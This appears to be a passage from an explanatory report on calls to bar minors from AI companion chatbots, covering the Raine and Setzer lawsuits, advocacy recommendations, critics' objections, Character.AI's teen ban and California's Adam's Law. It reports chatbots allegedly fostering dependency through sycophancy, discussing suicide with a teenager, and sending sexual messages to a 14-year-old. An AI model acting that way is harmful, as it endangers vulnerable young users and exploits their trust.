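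A handful of cases also cannot show how common such deaths are. Plaintiffs' lawyers in the coordinated California cases said in a filed memorandum that ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States as of August 2025. At close to the national suicide rate, thousands of people in a group that large would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. Some would probably have mentioned their distress to it. OpenAI estimated in autumn 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its users, or 1.2 million people, expressed suicidal thoughts or plans to ChatGPT in a given week. That figure shows how many people ChatGPT's replies could harm or help, but not how many they have harmed or helped.

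More anecdotes would not solve this problem. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026) reports that hundreds of people have contacted Meetali Jain, a lawyer for Setzer's family, to blame chatbots for suicides, delusions or dependency. Their accounts deserve investigation, but people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to contact her. The adults who credit Nomi with saving their lives are a sample biased in the other direction.

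Individual cases are better for learning how harm might happen. Raine told his therapist he had no suicidal thoughts while sending ChatGPT message after message about them. A survey or a test with an invented teenager would probably miss that sort of concealment. Whoever wins the lawsuit, it gives clinicians a reason to ask patients about chatbots, as Hyler recommends. In Setzer's case, the screenshots show a chatbot exchanging sexual messages with a 14-year-old, which would be unacceptable even if it had nothing to do with his death.

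This is enough to justify some precaution. Doctors report suspected drug side effects one patient at a time, and regulators sometimes issue a warning before anyone knows how common the problem is. Vasan's statement that companions "can cause serious harm" is reasonable as a warning of that kind. It would not support a claim that companions are raising the teenage suicide rate, and she did not make that claim in the interview.

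### Why it matters that Raine used ChatGPT

In August 2025, Vasan warned about AI companions. Raine's parents say he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by November. An age limit that covered only companion apps would not have kept him from using ChatGPT. A parent who had heard Vasan's warning might still have thought a homework tool was safe.

The plaintiffs in the California cases argue in their memorandum that ChatGPT made users dependent by remembering intimate details, acting like a human, being sycophantic and always being available. Vasan makes much the same complaint about companions. If the plaintiffs are right, Raine's case supports her explanation of the harm but weakens the distinction between companions and other chatbots, because the harm depends on how the chatbot behaves and what the teenager uses it for.

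Torney's broader definition of a companion, which depends on how someone uses the chatbot, would cover Raine's case. But that definition is hard to turn into a rule about who may open an account, because one teenager may confide in the same product that another uses for homework. The November 2025 assessment avoided this difficulty by warning teenagers against using general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. That advice is easiest to follow when someone deliberately seeks support. According to his parents, Raine started by using the chatbot for homework and gradually turned to it for support, and neither they nor his therapist knew.

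## Her call to keep under-18s off AI companions, and the objections

Vasan wants everyone under 18 to stay off AI companions in their current form. In an April 2025 press statement, she said, "Until there are stronger safeguards, kids should not be using them. Period." She also said that companies "can build better", so she was asking them to fix the products rather than abandon them. She did not say which safeguards would be enough.

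### The comparison with medicines

When Harrison Dupré asked about Character.AI's decision to admit minors, Vasan called it "reckless" and compared the app to a medicine. She said the US Food and Drug Administration has a process for making sure a medicine is safe for children, and "we wouldn't just give it to kids because it works on adults". Character.AI had repeatedly declined to tell journalists how it had assessed the app's safety for teenagers, so outsiders could not tell whether it had done comparable testing.

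Medicine is less strict than Vasan implied. American doctors are allowed to prescribe children drugs the FDA has approved only for adults, and they often do. But a doctor weighs the risk for a particular child and can stop the treatment, and nobody does that when a 14-year-old downloads an app. Her main point, that the company should have to show the product is safe before children use it, still holds.

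She did not say what such a test would measure. In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Bernstein (2026) proposes that a company should have to show before launch that its companion stays within guardrails, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. For companions already on the market, a regulator could order a recall, as regulators can with cars and medical devices.

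Bernstein argues that the laws people call "bans" on companions for minors are really recalls, because a company can bring its product back once it has made it safe. More than a third of drug applications to the FDA first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. Recalling a chatbot would also be easier than recalling a car, since the company could change or disable a feature remotely.

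This fits Vasan's "until" well, but the third test is difficult. To show that a companion does not displace friendships, researchers would have to follow teenagers who were using it while the regulator kept it from everyone else. Drug trials do this with consent, small numbers of participants and close monitoring, and a trial of companions could do the same. However, the trial would take months at least, and the company might have replaced the model by the end.

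Bernstein also goes further than Vasan's age limit. She would let regulators recall companions from adults if the products encouraged suicide or induced psychosis.

### What the two assessments recommend

The November 2025 assessment extended the advice to general-purpose chatbots, but only when teenagers use them for mental health or emotional support. A teenager could still use ChatGPT for homework. The advice against using chatbots for support was also conditional, applying "unless significant product modifications are made".

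*The dangers of AI companions* (Greenfield, 2025) summarises Common Sense Media's April recommendations. Common Sense Media and Brainstorm made the November recommendations jointly, according to Common Sense Media's press release. Vasan directs Brainstorm and so shares responsibility for them, but they are not her own words.

| Source of the request | For parents | For companies |
|---|---|---|
| Vasan, April 2025 | Keep children off companions until there are stronger safeguards | "Build better" |
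| Common Sense Media, April 2025 | Allow no companions under 18; learn about the technology and its risks | Check ages by something stronger than the user's word |
| Common Sense Media and Brainstorm, November 2025 | Don't allow chatbots for mental health or emotional support; discuss which uses are appropriate; watch for dependency; make sure teenagers have trusted adults and real care | Fix mental health support or disable it for teenagers; stop encouraging engagement in these conversations; state the chatbot's limits clearly and repeatedly; fix guardrails that weaken in long conversations; cover conditions beyond suicide and self-harm |

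Common Sense Media also called for more research in April. In November, Vasan warned that the chatbot replaces professional care and the people around a teenager, when it should lead the teenager to them.

The request to disable mental health support is the hardest to carry out well. A chatbot that refused to discuss anything emotional might turn away a teenager who had confided in nobody else. The joint recommendations seem to allow for this, since the press release says the goal should be a "rapid handoff" to human care.

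### Is it realistic to tell teenagers to stay away?

In June 2026, the American Academy of Pediatrics considered a broader version of this advice. A clinician had asked whether to tell families to avoid chatbots altogether, especially for children under 15. The academy replied that this was "likely not realistic" and not the most helpful message for most families. Two-thirds of teenagers aged 13 to 17 use chatbots, and companies have built them into search engines, social media and games.

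Vasan has not told families to avoid all chatbots, so she and the academy have little conflict over companions. The academy relays Common Sense Media's recommendation against companions for under-18s without disputing it, and warns that young people may mistake these products for true friends.

The two sides differ more over emotional support. The academy lists a place to rehearse relationships and "a nonjudgmental space for sharing emotions" among the possible benefits of AI for young adolescents. Under the November recommendations, parents should not allow the second use. The academy instead suggests that parents watch for lost sleep, social withdrawal or mentions of an AI friend, and ask their children to show them how they use the chatbot.

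Doctors have a practical reason to prefer the academy's approach, because a teenager who has heard that chatbots are forbidden may be less willing to admit to confiding in one. Vasan presumably sees the problem, since her podcast episode for clinicians was about patients who already talk to an AI every night.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, disagrees with the November advice more directly. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children*, he writes that if a child is struggling with homework or a problem with other people at school, it is "fine, probably even healthy" to talk it out with a language model. He accepts that children's relationships with these models can become unhealthy. He favours a law that would make large AI companies verify or detect users' ages, restrict content for minors and offer parental controls. He notes that lawsuits had already pushed OpenAI to adopt all three.

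Ball would leave the choice to parents, while Vasan would keep minors off companions whatever their parents think. Bernstein sides with Vasan here, arguing that children routinely get around parental controls and that companies have little incentive to enforce them.

Ball also warns that restrictions could backfire. A teenager who dislikes them can switch to a website hosted abroad that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. That site might have no guardrails and give parents no way to see what is happening. To address foreign competition, Bernstein proposes having Apple and Google remove non-compliant apps from their US stores. Removal would make the apps harder to find but would not stop a teenager from opening a foreign website.

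Neither of them has figures on how many teenagers would switch. Ball does not treat the risk as a reason to have no child safety laws. The risk also applies to his own proposal, because his example is a child evading parental controls. For Vasan, the risk is greatest among the heaviest users, who have the most reason to look for a replacement.

### Age checks, free speech and privacy

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to how governments would enforce an age limit. To exclude minors reliably, a company must also check the ages of its adult users, who may not want to hand over a face scan or an identity document to talk to a chatbot. In 2025 the EFF told a California legislator that age verification "threatens the free speech and privacy of all users", according to The Markup. It also said the bill, a forerunner of the state's first chatbot law, "would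 not survive First Amendment scrutiny" as written.

This conflicts with the positions of Common Sense Media, which called the apps' reliance on self-reported ages "woefully inadequate", and of Vasan's colleague Djordjevic, who supports age verification. It does not conflict with Vasan's advice to families, which parents can follow without anyone checking an ID. She does not appear to have taken a public position on age verification. But her advice alone would not protect teenagers whose parents have never heard of AI companions, and protecting them would require some kind of age check.

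Ball shares part of the EFF's concern. He expects the First Amendment to limit laws about what chatbots may discuss, though he considers the extent of minors' speech rights unsettled. Bernstein replies that regulators would target design features, such as flattery and simulated distress when a user leaves, rather than ideas. She adds that courts have so far declined to treat companions' output as protected speech. The judge in the Setzer case declined only provisionally, so her ruling is a weak precedent.

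Replika and Nomi are adults-only apps, so their makers agree with Vasan about who should use them. Nomi's founder, Alex Cardinell, told Harrison Dupré that children should not use "Nomi or any other conversational AI app", which, taken literally, is stricter than anything Vasan has asked for. But he supports stronger age checks only if they "fully maintain user privacy and anonymity". Both apps took users' word for their age, so the companies disagree with the assessment about what a company must do to make an adults-only rule work.

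### Character.AI's ban as a practical test

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November. It would restrict them in the meantime and build a separate experience for minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Because the company chose this itself, the free-speech objection mostly no longer applied. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, said the First Amendment encourages private companies to make such decisions.

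Questions remained about privacy and whether the age checks would work. Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother, called the company's plan for verifying ages "meaningless without transparency of how this will be achieved". Meetali Jain, a lawyer for the family, called the ban a good first step but said it did not change the incentives behind the design, which can also harm adults.

Teenagers could still use parts of the app, but they could no longer talk freely with characters they had come to know, and some grieved for them. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the ban but warned that children might feel as if "their best friend just died". In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, she said that at least some suicidal behaviour had followed the abrupt loss of a companion. She asked California's public health department to warn parents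 to watch their children in the weeks after the cut-off. The department did not tell KQED whether it would.

Character.AI said it was phasing the change in slowly. It limited daily chat time before the deadline and gave teenagers lists of mental health resources and other online forums. Torney, of Common Sense Media, thought this was better than stopping all at once but still too fast. "Character.AI built this problem and now they're pulling the plug," he said. He wanted a more gradual reduction, help reaching clinicians, and guidance for parents on recognising dependency.

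His organisation had spent months saying that minors should not use such products at all. The complaint is consistent with that, because keeping a new user out is different from cutting off someone who already depends on the product. Vasan had made a related point in April, when she said that companies can't begin by letting children in "and then take that back". Halpern's warning is therefore a reason to test products before release and to withdraw untested ones carefully, but a poor reason to let children keep using them indefinitely.

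As of December 2026, there appears to be no published evidence on whether the ban worked. Character.AI is best placed to say how many minors passed as adults, but only researchers who followed the teenagers after they left could say how many moved to another chatbot. Halpern's fears also remain untested, since she gave her warning before the cut-off.

### The law as of December 2026

California considered a conditional ban in 2025. Assembly Bill 1064 would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of having sexually explicit conversations with a child, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. Common Sense Media sponsored the bill. The condition resembles Vasan's, but she does not appear to have endorsed this bill or any of the others described here.

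Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, reproduced in a later California Legislature analysis, he called the interactions "abhorrent" but said the state could not prepare young people for a future full of AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether". In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign.

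Newsom's objection applies to any conditional ban whose condition no product can meet. Testers can eventually push almost any chatbot into a bad reply, so the "foreseeably capable" standard might have excluded nearly all of them. The objection applies less to Vasan's advice, because she leaves teenagers free to use general-purpose chatbots for other things. But she would also need to say how rare dangerous replies must be before she would accept a companion for minors.

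*Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Newsom signed a narrower bill, Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), in the same week. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. A company that knows a user is a minor must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

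California has since replaced those rules for minors with Senate Bill 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. That summer, the EFF urged a veto of a separate bill on social media. Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027, so teenagers do not yet have these protections.

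Under Adam's Law, a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that, for apps, the phone's operating system will collect the user's age at set-up and pass on an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. For websites, the state's proposed rules would accept face analysis, identity documents, or cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor, but not a user's own statement of age. The cryptographic methods might satisfy Nomi's demand for anonymity.

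The law defines a companion by what it can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too. That matters because Raine used ChatGPT. The text of the law, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), includes these rules for companies that admit children:

- By default, the chatbot must not draw on past conversations or send push notifications, with some exceptions on memory for those aged 16 and over. Children may chat for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.
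- The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have feelings, flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.
- If the company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.
- The company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, and must submit to independent audits.

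Several of these rules address Vasan's complaints about sycophancy and dependency. They may be the "stronger safeguards" she asked for, at least on paper, but she does not appear to have said whether they would be enough. They are still less strict than the drug model, because a company assesses its own chatbot and can release it without the state's approval, whereas a drug maker has to wait for the FDA's.

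Adam's Law could also lead more companies to ban minors, as Character.AI did. A company that excludes minors has to check ages and explain publicly how it does so, but it avoids most of the law's other duties. For a small companion app, excluding minors may be cheaper than meeting those duties.

At the federal level, the GUARD Act comes closest to an outright age limit. Senators introduced it in October 2025, and Bernstein describes it as barring platforms from giving minors accounts that let them interact with chatbots that simulate human relationships. The bill is stricter than Vasan's position in one respect, because she would let children use companions that had become safe, while the bill would require a company to stop simulating companionship before readmitting them.

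Congress does not appear to have passed the GUARD Act by December 2026. The House approved a package of children's online safety measures in late June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate left its future unclear. Several senators had called the package "toothless". On 5 August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some dealing with chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

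Another Senate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, is closer to Ball's approach. John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed it in June 2026 to make chatbot companies put child safety, privacy and "parental empowerment" first, as Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports.
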